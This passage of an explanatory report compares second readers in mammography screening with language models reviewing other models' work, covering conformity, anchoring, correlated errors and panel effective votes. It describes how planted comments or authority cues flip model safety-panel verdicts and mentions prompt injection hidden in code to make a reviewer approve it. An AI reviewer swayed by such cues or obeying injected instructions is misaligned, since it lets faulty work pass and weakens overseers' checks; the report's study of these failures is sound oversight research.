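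- The software can be a separate reader. One person reads the mammogram, the software gives its own verdict, and people arbitrate if the two disagree.
- The software can sort the cases. Its score determines whether one person or two will read a mammogram.
- The software can mark the images. A person sees its boxes while reading and makes the decision.

Using software resembles blinded double reading only when the software and the human read separately, because then neither verdict can influence the other. When software sorts or marks mammograms, its output can influence the human reader as a known first verdict would. Programmes can also combine sorting and marking, as a Swedish trial did.

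One reason to expect software to miss different cancers than radiologists do is that its makers can train it on mammograms from women whose cancer was found only later, and so teach it signs that radiologists overlooked. The Swedish trial's program was trained partly on such mammograms, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

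### Google's program on 116,000 British mammograms

The Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening (AIMS) study tested a program made by Google, and Google staff were among the researchers. The study produced two papers in March 2026. In the first, Kelly and colleagues ran the program on stored mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. They counted every cancer diagnosed in the 39 months after the screen, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening round. Many of these cancers may not have been visible on the first mammogram, so the sensitivities are low for both people and software.

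| | First human reader | Software |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 54.1% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| Women flagged | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Women with cancer flagged, per 1,000 screened | 7.5 | 9.3 |

The software flagged about five more healthy women for each extra woman with cancer. It did best with women attending for the first time. It flagged 7.1% of them, compared with the first reader's 11.8%, but caught slightly more of those with cancer. Among returning women, it flagged more than the human readers did. Human readers can compare a returning woman's mammogram with her earlier ones, which the software does not analyse.

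The program flagged a quarter of the women who later had an interval cancer, but marked the exact site of the cancer in only 58% of these cases. In the others, a recall might have led to the diagnosis only if the clinic's staff had looked beyond the marked spot.

Kelly and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the program had replaced the second human reader. Before arbitration, the first reader and the program together flagged 231 cancers that the two people had missed, and missed 40 that the two people had flagged. The program's misses therefore overlapped less with the first reader's than a second person's did. Part of the advantage may come from blinding, since second readers at four of the five services could see the first verdict. But Cooper and colleagues found no sign that English second readers copy a colleague's all-clear verdicts, so blinding probably explains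 little of the advantage.

The program was harder to set up in a working clinic. In 2023, the team ran it at two London services without letting it affect anyone's care. With thresholds based on older mammograms, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, more than twice as many as the first human readers did. Relying on those settings would have given a service's arbitrators more cases than they could handle. After the team raised the thresholds, it flagged 6.7% and 10%.

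### Seventy extra cancers before arbitration, nine after

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), the second AIMS paper, tested how arbitrators would handle the software's flags. The team selected 50,000 women from two London centres, and 45,602 remained after exclusions. For each woman, they combined the first reader's original verdict either with the second reader's or with the software's. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under their own centre's rules. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader had flagged.

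After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% and specificity 96.8% with the software, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% with two people. The researchers had decided in advance to call the software non-inferior if they could rule out a loss of five percentage points in sensitivity. That is a lenient test, because a loss of five points would mean missing about a tenth of the cancers that two people find. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better, so the software would also have passed a much stricter test.

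The software reduced the number of human readings by 46% rather than half, because it could not process 8.7% of the mammograms, such as those of women with breast implants, and these would still need two people. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, as the researchers assumed, the first centre would save 36% of its reading time and the second 44%.

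The next table shows how many women with cancer each pair of readers flagged and how many the arbitrators then recalled, both calculated from Warren and colleagues' percentages.

| When the cancer was originally found | Women | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | Person and software: flagged | Person and software: recalled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At this screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
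| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, a human reader and the software together had flagged 70 more women with cancer than two human readers had. After arbitration, the difference was nine. The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women with cancer whom it had flagged. The service had originally found cancer in 13 of these women at that screen. The other 80 had cancers that were found later.

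Software with different blind spots is most useful when it flags a cancer that people tend to miss. Under arbitration, though, people review that flag, and they are likely to have the same difficulty as the first reader. If they see nothing wrong at the marked spot, they will send the woman home. A second reader's different blind spots therefore help only with cancers that people can recognise once these are pointed out. With two human readers, the arbitrators recalled 21 of the 51 flagged women whose cancer was originally found after this screen, compared with 31 of 124 with the software.

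In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026), who work at Google, call the 93 decisions mistakes and want research on building trust and explaining the software's verdicts. That may help in some cases, but in others the software had given the arbitrators poor evidence. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of those 84, the software had marked the wrong place. In another 20, it had marked the cancer but also at least one spot without cancer.

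The arbitrators had other reasons for doubt. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, against about half of all the women arbitrated in the software's arm. If a spot had not changed since the last screen, an arbitrator might reasonably have judged it harmless. The program also did not show how suspicious it rated each spot, so a borderline flag looked the same as a strong one.

Accepting every flag would not be a good solution, because the arbitrators also overruled the software for 2,307 healthy women. Recalling everyone they dismissed would have meant about 25 false recalls for each woman with cancer, compared with 6.5 per extra cancer from the second reader's flags in the Dutch series. Warren and colleagues suggest sending only the software's highest-confidence flags straight to recall, but they did not test this. Their suggestion resembles the Dutch rule under which strong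 suspicions bypass the arbitrator.

### Lone flags in Stockholm

An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested software as a separate reader on women attending screening (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and a program read each mammogram, and the radiologists did not know the program's verdict. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, the case went to a consensus discussion. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that, among 55,581 women, one radiologist plus the software was non-inferior to two radiologists at finding cancer.

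A follow-up analysis examined how the consensus discussions treated flags from different sources. The figures come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*.

| Flagged by | Recalled after discussion | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---:|---:|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the software | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
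| Software and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

For every 1,000 cases that only the software had flagged, the discussions led to 46 recalls and about ten cancer diagnoses. For every 1,000 that only one radiologist had flagged, they led to 142 recalls and about five cancer diagnoses. The radiologists seem to have demanded more evidence before acting on the software's flags than on a colleague's, although cases flagged only by the software were about twice as likely to end in a cancer diagnosis.

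Still, these figures don't prove that the radiologists dismissed too many of the software's flags, because the radiologists may have picked out the few real cancers and correctly dismissed the rest. The researchers plan to count interval cancers among the women whose flags were dismissed, which should help show whether the dismissals were correct.

The second row of the table shows that, of the women recalled after both radiologists flagged them and the software did not, only one in 40 had cancer. The radiologists gave a second human opinion much more weight than it deserved in these cases. A separate reader's decision not to flag a case can therefore also help arbitrators, if they are willing to take it into account.

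### Sorting and marking in the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by a program called Transpara. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it and whether they could see the program's marks. The program did not replace a reader by giving a separate verdict.

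| Score | Approximate share of mammograms | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious spots |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | One | None |
| 8–9 | 20% | One | Available after a first look |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Available after a first look |

The radiologists could see the software's score from the start, but they read the images without its marks before switching them on. When there were two readers, the second could also see the first one's verdict, as is usual in that region. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, the radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In AIMS, by contrast, a flag from the software was only a reason to discuss the case.

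The next table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

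| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in recalls. This trial is stronger evidence than AIMS that software can safely reduce radiologists' workload, because it was randomised and the decisions affected real patients.

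ecancer reports 12% fewer interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, in the group screened with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial only just ruled out the 20% increase it was designed to exclude. It therefore supports the claim that one radiologist can safely read most mammograms with this software, but does not yet show that the software reduces interval cancers.

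The extra cancers again raise the question of overdiagnosis. The software group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar, yet over two years doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the software group. Many of these may have otherwise appeared at the next screening round or later, while others may never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, so we cannot tell from its increase from 73.8% to 80.5% how many cancers were of each kind.

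The types of extra cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of these, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. The software group had 12 more high-grade in situ cancers than the other group, but no more low-grade ones. The next screening round would be more informative, because the software group should have fewer cancers then if the program simply found them earlier.

MASAI does not show which part of the arrangement found the extra cancers. Radiologists may have seen more cancers because of the marks, looked harder at suspicious mammograms because of the scores, or dismissed fewer correct flags because of the instruction for the top 1%. The comparison group used non-blinded double reading, which found fewer cancers than blinded reading in the Dutch alternate-month study, so the software might have a smaller advantage over two blinded readers.

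### Following wrong marks and ignoring right ones

A reader who sees the software's output may accept its mistakes, just as a second reader may copy a colleague's. Sorting increases this risk, because a low score reassures the radiologist and also means that no second reader will check the exam for errors. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. The remaining 10% to 13% would have had only one human reader in MASAI. The interval cancer results suggest that this did not cause many more misses overall, but they cannot show whether radiologists deferred to low scores in particular cases.

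Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied deference more directly. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, they saw boxes drawn by either a program or one of five other radiologists. The researchers randomised both the source of the boxes and whether to reveal it. All the boxes looked alike, and the second reader could accept them, dismiss them or add others.

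Each second reader judged both breasts of every woman, making 1,760 readings. The first reader, human or software, had raised a false alarm in 394 of them, and the second reader did not correct 201 of these. The first reader had missed a cancer in 52, and the second reader also missed it in 32 of these. So second readers failed to correct about half of the errors they were shown.

No group read the mammograms without seeing the boxes, so that result does not measure deference. The second reader would have made the same mistake on some of the 201 false alarms anyway. Comparing human and software first readers is more useful. After adjustment, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when a given error came from the software rather than a human. Most of this difference came from false alarms. Telling readers where the boxes came from raised from 13.6% to 19.1% the share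 of cases in which they corrected an error.

Radiologists rejected 63% of the software's false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. They could probably see that the calcium was harmless, whereas the masses the software marked often looked suspicious to them too.

Despite the extra scrutiny, the final decision was correct less often when the software read first (80.8% of readings) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), mainly because this program raised more false alarms. The second readers also dismissed 13 of the software's correct flags. Readers may behave differently in routine screening, since nearly two in five of the women in this study had cancer and no patient was waiting for the result.

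In this study and in both arbitration studies, radiologists tended to be more sceptical of software than of a colleague. This protects healthy women from false recalls, but it also leads radiologists to dismiss some of the cancers that only the software flagged. Warren and colleagues propose showing readers how the software's past flags turned out, which might teach them when to believe it. After that study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the program, the second-lowest of five options.

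Software also has weaknesses that a check by another person does not remove. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a study of machines from several makers, found that one program performed considerably worse on images from Philips machines, even with a threshold chosen for them. A program used for every mammogram at a centre would repeat the same kind of miss every day, whereas a weak human reader affects only some women because colleagues take other shifts.

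### The EDITH trial

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a British trial that began recruiting in November 2026, compares separate reading and sorting by software with double reading by people. It will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its budget is £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

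About 30 centres will take part in the trial, according to its entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025). Each centre will use one program chosen at random from those approved for the trial. Each clinic day at a centre is randomly assigned to one of three arrangements.

- Two people read each mammogram, as they do now.
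- One person reads each mammogram and the software acts as the second reader.
- The software scores each mammogram first. One person reads those with low scores and two read those with high scores, and all of them know the software's result. Cases with very high scores always go to arbitration.

In all three arrangements, people arbitrate disagreements. The trial will first compare how many cancers each arrangement finds and how many women it recalls. The researchers consider one extra cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They will also count arbitrations, so the trial should show whether ordinary clinics save as much time as the AIMS simulation did.

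EDITH can settle whether software used as a separate reader finds more cancers after working arbitrators have made their decisions. AIMS gives reason to doubt that it does, since the difference after arbitration was only about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women. But most of the AIMS arbitrators had never used such software. Arbitrators who use it for months and learn which of its flags turn out to be cancer might dismiss fewer correct flags, or might trust the software too much.

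The trial should also compare interval cancer rates more precisely than MASAI did, though only after at least three years of follow-up. With about 220,000 women in each group and the usual English rate of 3 interval cancers per 1,000, each group would have around 660, compared with fewer than 100 per group in MASAI. That would narrow the margin of error on the comparison from roughly 30% to about 11%, so a 12% reduction would be just large enough to detect.

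EDITH cannot measure how much the software adds to a single reader, because it has no group in which one person reads without software. The sorting arrangement changes both the number of readers and what they know, so either change could explain a difference from ordinary double reading. Researchers would need to hide the score from some readers to find out whether seeing it misleads them.

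## Language models that review other models' work

A model reviewer that sees an earlier wrong verdict often repeats it, and separate model reviewers make many of the same mistakes. In three studies from 2026, panels of nine to 21 model judges provided about as much information as two to four independent judges would. Giving each reviewer a fresh start, the equivalent of blinding, prevents copying, but it doesn't prevent shared mistakes and can hide information the reviewer needs.

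### One model writes, another checks

A language model produces text, including computer code, in response to the instructions, documents and conversation in its context. In a typical review, one model writes a program or answers a question, then a reviewer model gets the task and the draft, and passes, rejects or corrects the draft. The reviewer may be a different model or another copy of the same model.

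Having one language model review another's work is closer to a bank's maker and checker than to double reading, because the reviewer has to look at the writer's work. It becomes double reading when two or more reviewers judge the same draft. Most of the choices people face in setting up a second check then have an equivalent for models.

| Check by people | Equivalent with models |
|---|---|
| Blinded reading | A fresh context without earlier verdicts |
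| Non-blinded reading | Earlier verdicts or scores left in the context |
| A colleague with different training | A model from another company or family |
| Either-reader rule | Rejecting the draft if any reviewer finds a fault |
| Majority of a group | A majority vote by a panel of models |
| Arbitration | A further model that settles disagreements |

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of arbitration. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 separately label how an AI agent checked its own code. An adjudicator then receives the same evidence and all three sets of labels and reasons. Unlike an arbitrator who sees only disputed mammograms, the adjudicator can correct an omission that all three models made. But it is not blinded, so the earlier labels may sway it.

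Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how review affects code written by models in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They gave 116 programming-contest problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, both since superseded. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, without running the code, and returned a final version. Hidden tests checked whether that version worked.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken | Cost per problem |
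|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Reviews improved the programs written by Codex, the weaker programmer, but not those written by Claude. As a reviewer, Codex broke far more of Claude's programs than it repaired. Claude working alone solved slightly more problems than Codex with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost. Similarly, in the skin biopsy study, a specialist working alone did as well as a generalist backed by specialists.

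These reviewers rewrote programs instead of just flagging faults, so some repairs may come from a second attempt at the problem. Xiang and colleagues did not test how well the writer would have done by starting again. Reviewers that only give a verdict also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a systematic tendency to reject code that meets its requirements.

### What a fresh context leaves out

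A fresh context can keep a reviewer from seeing earlier verdicts on a draft and the conversation in which the writer produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a fresh session found 27.1% of the errors, and reviews in a session with the full history found 28.3%. When the model reviewed the work a second time in the same session, with its first review in view, it found 22.7%, and 21.0% of the faults it reported were real, compared with 31.5% in a fresh session.

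On a measure that combines these two rates, the fresh session did significantly better than the repeated review, but not significantly better than a single review in the original session. Song first reported an advantage over both, then excluded a run whose records could not be verified. The experiment therefore supports using a fresh session for a second review, but offers little evidence that having the writer's history makes a first review worse.

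In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) tested what the reviewer loses without that history. Farrag used other models to prepare the material, planting nine faults in each of 47 software design documents and writing a matching conversation between a developer and a model for each one. Claude Opus then reviewed each document both with and without the conversation.

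| Kind of fault | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| The document omits an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts an agreement | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The fault is visible in the document itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

In one document, the developer had asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design specified five minutes. A reviewer who sees only the design has no reason to object. The 0.2% figure is low because Farrag chose contradictions that the document alone did not reveal. The last row is a better test of whether the conversation biases the reviewer, and it shows no measurable harm.

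The conversation contained requirements but no opinion on whether the finished document was correct. These results therefore support giving a model reviewer the requirements and withholding earlier verdicts, just as a pathology laboratory can share a patient's history without the first diagnosis. One weakness is that other models, not people, decided whether each review had found a planted fault.

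### Verdicts that change after an earlier one

Experiments on conformity among models borrow a method from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had people answer simple questions after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants conformed about 32% of the time, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced a similar test for models, BenchForm, built from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. It tested 11 models alone and then with six simulated participants who answered first. When the participants gave a wrong answer, five large models abandoned 23.5% of their correct answers on average. The rate was 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, 24.4% for GPT-4o and 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B. A small model, Qwen2 7B, abandoned 95.3%.

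The others' accuracy in earlier rounds also affected how often the models changed their answers. The five large models abandoned 31.3% of their correct answers when the others had been right before and then gave a wrong answer. They abandoned 47.2% when the others had been wrong before and then gave the right answer, apparently because the earlier mistakes made them less likely to accept the group's answers. The conformity rate probably includes some answers that would have changed anyway, since models don't always answer the same way twice.

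*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) included a control for this. Six open-weight models each judged whether items such as user questions were harmful, then judged the same items again after reading six invented comments. In the control condition, all six commenters abstained. The table shows how often the models wrongly flagged harmless items.

| Condition | Average reviewer | Majority of six reviewers |
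|---|---:|---:|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six others abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six others wrongly say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

All six models judged a question about gutting a fish to be safe, then flagged it after reading the comments. The panel did worse than its average member because four votes were enough to flag an item, and four of the models nearly always followed the comments.

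The models followed warnings much more often than reassurances. When the comments contradicted a model's verdict in the control condition, it switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time but to "safe" only 16.8%. The share of harmful items the panel missed therefore rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. English second readers of mammograms showed a similar pattern, following some of the first reader's recalls but not the passes, though the causes may be quite different.

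Newer models are not reliably more resistant. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini switched to a wrong "unsafe" verdict on 8% to 20% of harmless items, depending on the dataset, and the later GPT-5.4 mini did so on 12% to 58%.

In everyday systems, the earlier verdict is often a score from a previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the context described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

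The effect was weakest in code review, where scores fell by 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. Judging a program's faults may depend less on opinion than judging an essay's, but the test included only five pieces of code.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 business messages that people had sorted into categories. An older program had put 222 of them in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it could not see the wrong category and 11.3% when it could. On the other 219 messages, showing it a wrong category reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

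The earlier category was always wrong, as in the randomised pathology trial, so following it could only do harm. BenchForm also tested what happened when the others were right. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by about 13 percentage points when they were right and 15 when they were wrong. So seeing an earlier verdict can make a model reviewer more or less accurate, depending on how often that verdict is right. Either way, the reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence than if the reviewer had not seen the verdict.

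Telling a model to ignore the earlier verdict works only some of the time. A warning kept GPT-4.1 from losing accuracy on the business messages, but its scores for a text still dropped. Hu and Qu found that telling one model to think independently reversed 44% of its changed verdicts. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the context is more reliable.

### Two reviewers who each miss 30% of faults

Suppose a program has 100 faults and each of two model reviewers misses 30. If their errors are independent, both miss 30% of 30%, or nine faults. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the formula used earlier for radiologists gives a joint miss rate of 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

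| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Caught only by the second reviewer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.9 | 27.9% | 2.1% |

With a correlation of 0.9, the second reviewer finds only about two of the 30 faults the first one missed.

Repeated reviews by the same model can come close to this. Farrag ran the reviewer that did not see the conversation three times on each document. On average, it missed 37.6% of the 141 omitted decisions. If the runs' errors had been independent, all three runs would have missed about seven of the decisions. They all missed 43, which implies a correlation of about 0.81 between any two runs.

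Part of the reason is that some omissions leave no trace in the document, just as some cancers don't show on a mammogram. Farrag checked whether another review found the omissions that two runs had missed. A third run, which read the same document without the conversation, found the omission in 11 of 140 comparisons, while a reviewer with the conversation found it in 121.

### Similar mistakes from different companies

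A different model used as the reviewer may still make the same mistakes as the first model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models from different companies.

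The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a correlation between misses. It is still relevant to reviewers that judge a draft by working out their own answer, because such a reviewer will pass a mistake that it also makes. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark written answers from a range of other models, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjustment for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions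 and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

Judges also favour answers from their own model family when they compare two answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from four families treated the same models' answers, and found a preference of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points for the judge's own family. A reviewer from another family avoids that preference, but may still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer.

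### What a panel's votes are worth

Statisticians can express shared errors as a number of effective votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average vote is about as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The first row of the table comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the next three from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), and the last from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check labels for online shopping.

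| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Various models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Unanimous verdicts are less reliable than they seem when judges share errors. Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

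Kohli estimates that people judging the same questions would provide four to six effective votes out of ten, about twice as many as the models. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct, which biases the comparison in favor of the human judges. The three leading models in the table have about the same error correlation as the blinded Dutch radiologists, 0.54, though the tasks are too different to conclude much from that.

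Choosing models from different companies does not always make their errors less correlated. In Hossain and colleagues' data, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, while Google's Gemini models had 0.40 among themselves. In the *SynthAVE* panel, however, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new family was more useful there than adding a new prompt.

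A more independent panel is not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open models to six leading ones. But the majority of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves. In Kohli's study, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel, whereas the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members. The number of effective votes helps in judging how much weight agreement deserves, but not whether a panel is worth its cost.

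Shared errors also limit arbitration, because two reviewers who make the same mistake never trigger it. Adding more models may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports 84 cases in which a specialised judging model was confident but wrong. The middle verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 73 of them.

These panels mostly sorted text or chose between answers, and there is less evidence on missed faults in code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that writers and reviewers share blind spots, but acknowledges that none of the papers it discusses directly measured this with one writer and one reviewer. Xiang and colleagues' results give a rough indication. Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failed programs and Claude repaired 26 of those 33, while each model repaired three of Claude's ten failures. Reviewing its own work clearly helped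 Codex, but the numbers are too small to establish how much a different model adds.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents writing the missile-defence program. Combining several versions was more reliable on average than using a single program. Unlike human programmers, agents can produce enough versions cheaply for this to be practical.

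### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Blinding a model is easier than blinding a person, because a model sees only what the system puts in its context or lets it look up. A model in a fresh session also doesn't remember earlier sessions, so a team can test the same reviewer on the same draft with and without an earlier verdict in one day, avoiding the long wait that the pathology trial needed. However, if every reviewer gets the same misleading summary or discussion, the whole panel can go wrong, as Hu and Qu's did.

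Re-reading also takes little time, though dealing with the results may take more. One of Farrag's document-only reviews took about 1.8 minutes and found 50.4% of all the planted faults, a total that includes faults only the conversation could reveal. Pooling three reviews, as under the either-reader rule, raised this to 54.4%, but someone would have had to check about 69 reported faults per document, before removing duplicates, instead of 23. A five-stage review took nine minutes and found only 44.9%.

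Copies of a model share all their training, while even radiologists from the same school have learned from different teachers, cases and mistakes. A company that uses one model to review all its code therefore risks missing the same kind of error in every project, a risk that mammogram software shares. This argument is based on how copies work, and Farrag's repeated reviews support it for only one model and one task.

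Social cues in a model's context affect its verdict even though it has no career to protect and no colleague to offend, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that four of six models tended to conform more when voting was public. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to answers attributed to human experts than to answers attributed to other models. In Hu and Qu's study, a wrong "safe" verdict attributed to a senior authority overturned 99.4% of one model's correct verdicts on harmful items, but none of the correct verdicts of two other models.

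A bank employee may refrain from fraud because a colleague must approve the payment, and a nurse may check less carefully because another nurse will check too. The claim that models respond similarly to an expected review rests only on argument. These experiments did not compare a writer model's work with and without the expectation of a review, so they provide no evidence that model review deters bad work or makes the writer careless.

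*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that AI agents should replace human inspection of code. It concedes that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots, and proposes using specialised models to review security. Here too, the paper doesn't measure whether the remedy reduces shared misses. It also warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the code to make the reviewer approve it. This differs from misleading a human checker with a forged invoice, because it exploits a model receiving its instructions and the material under review in the same context.

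## How to test whether a second reader is working

There are four ways to test a second reader. Counting the second reader's extra catches comes first because it needs only the records a service already has. Following passed cases comes last because it can take years. All four need each reader's original verdict, so they work only if the database doesn't overwrite it with the agreed result.

| Test | Bad result | Another possible explanation |
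|---|---|---|
| Count the faults only the second reader caught | Hardly any, or a great many false alarms for each one | The first reader misses very little |
| Compare agreement with and without sight of the first verdict | Clearly more agreement when the verdict is visible | The first verdict pointed to something real |
| Plant known faults | The second reader passes many of them | The planted faults are harder than real ones |
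| Follow passed cases to later outcomes | Many had a fault that was visible at the time | The fault looks obvious only in hindsight |

### Faults that only the second reader caught

The English centres in Cooper and colleagues' study found 9,656 cancers. The first reader flagged 8,783 of them and the second flagged 9,343, so both must have flagged 8,470. That leaves 313 that only the first reader flagged and 873, or 9% of the total, that only the second did. Together, the cancers that only one reader flagged make up 12% of the total, which is within the Royal College of Radiologists' target range of 5% to 15%.

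A count near zero is a warning only if the second reader has read enough cases. English second readers caught about one extra cancer in every 1,284 readings. A second reader who catches cancers at that rate has a one in 20 chance of catching none in 3,850 readings. English readers must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and someone who read half of those as the second reader would catch about two extra cancers on average. One year's count is therefore weak evidence about one reader. Pooling all the readers gives a more reliable figure but can hide the weak ones, as it would have in Duijm and colleagues' series, where two of the eight radiologists made most of the extra detections.

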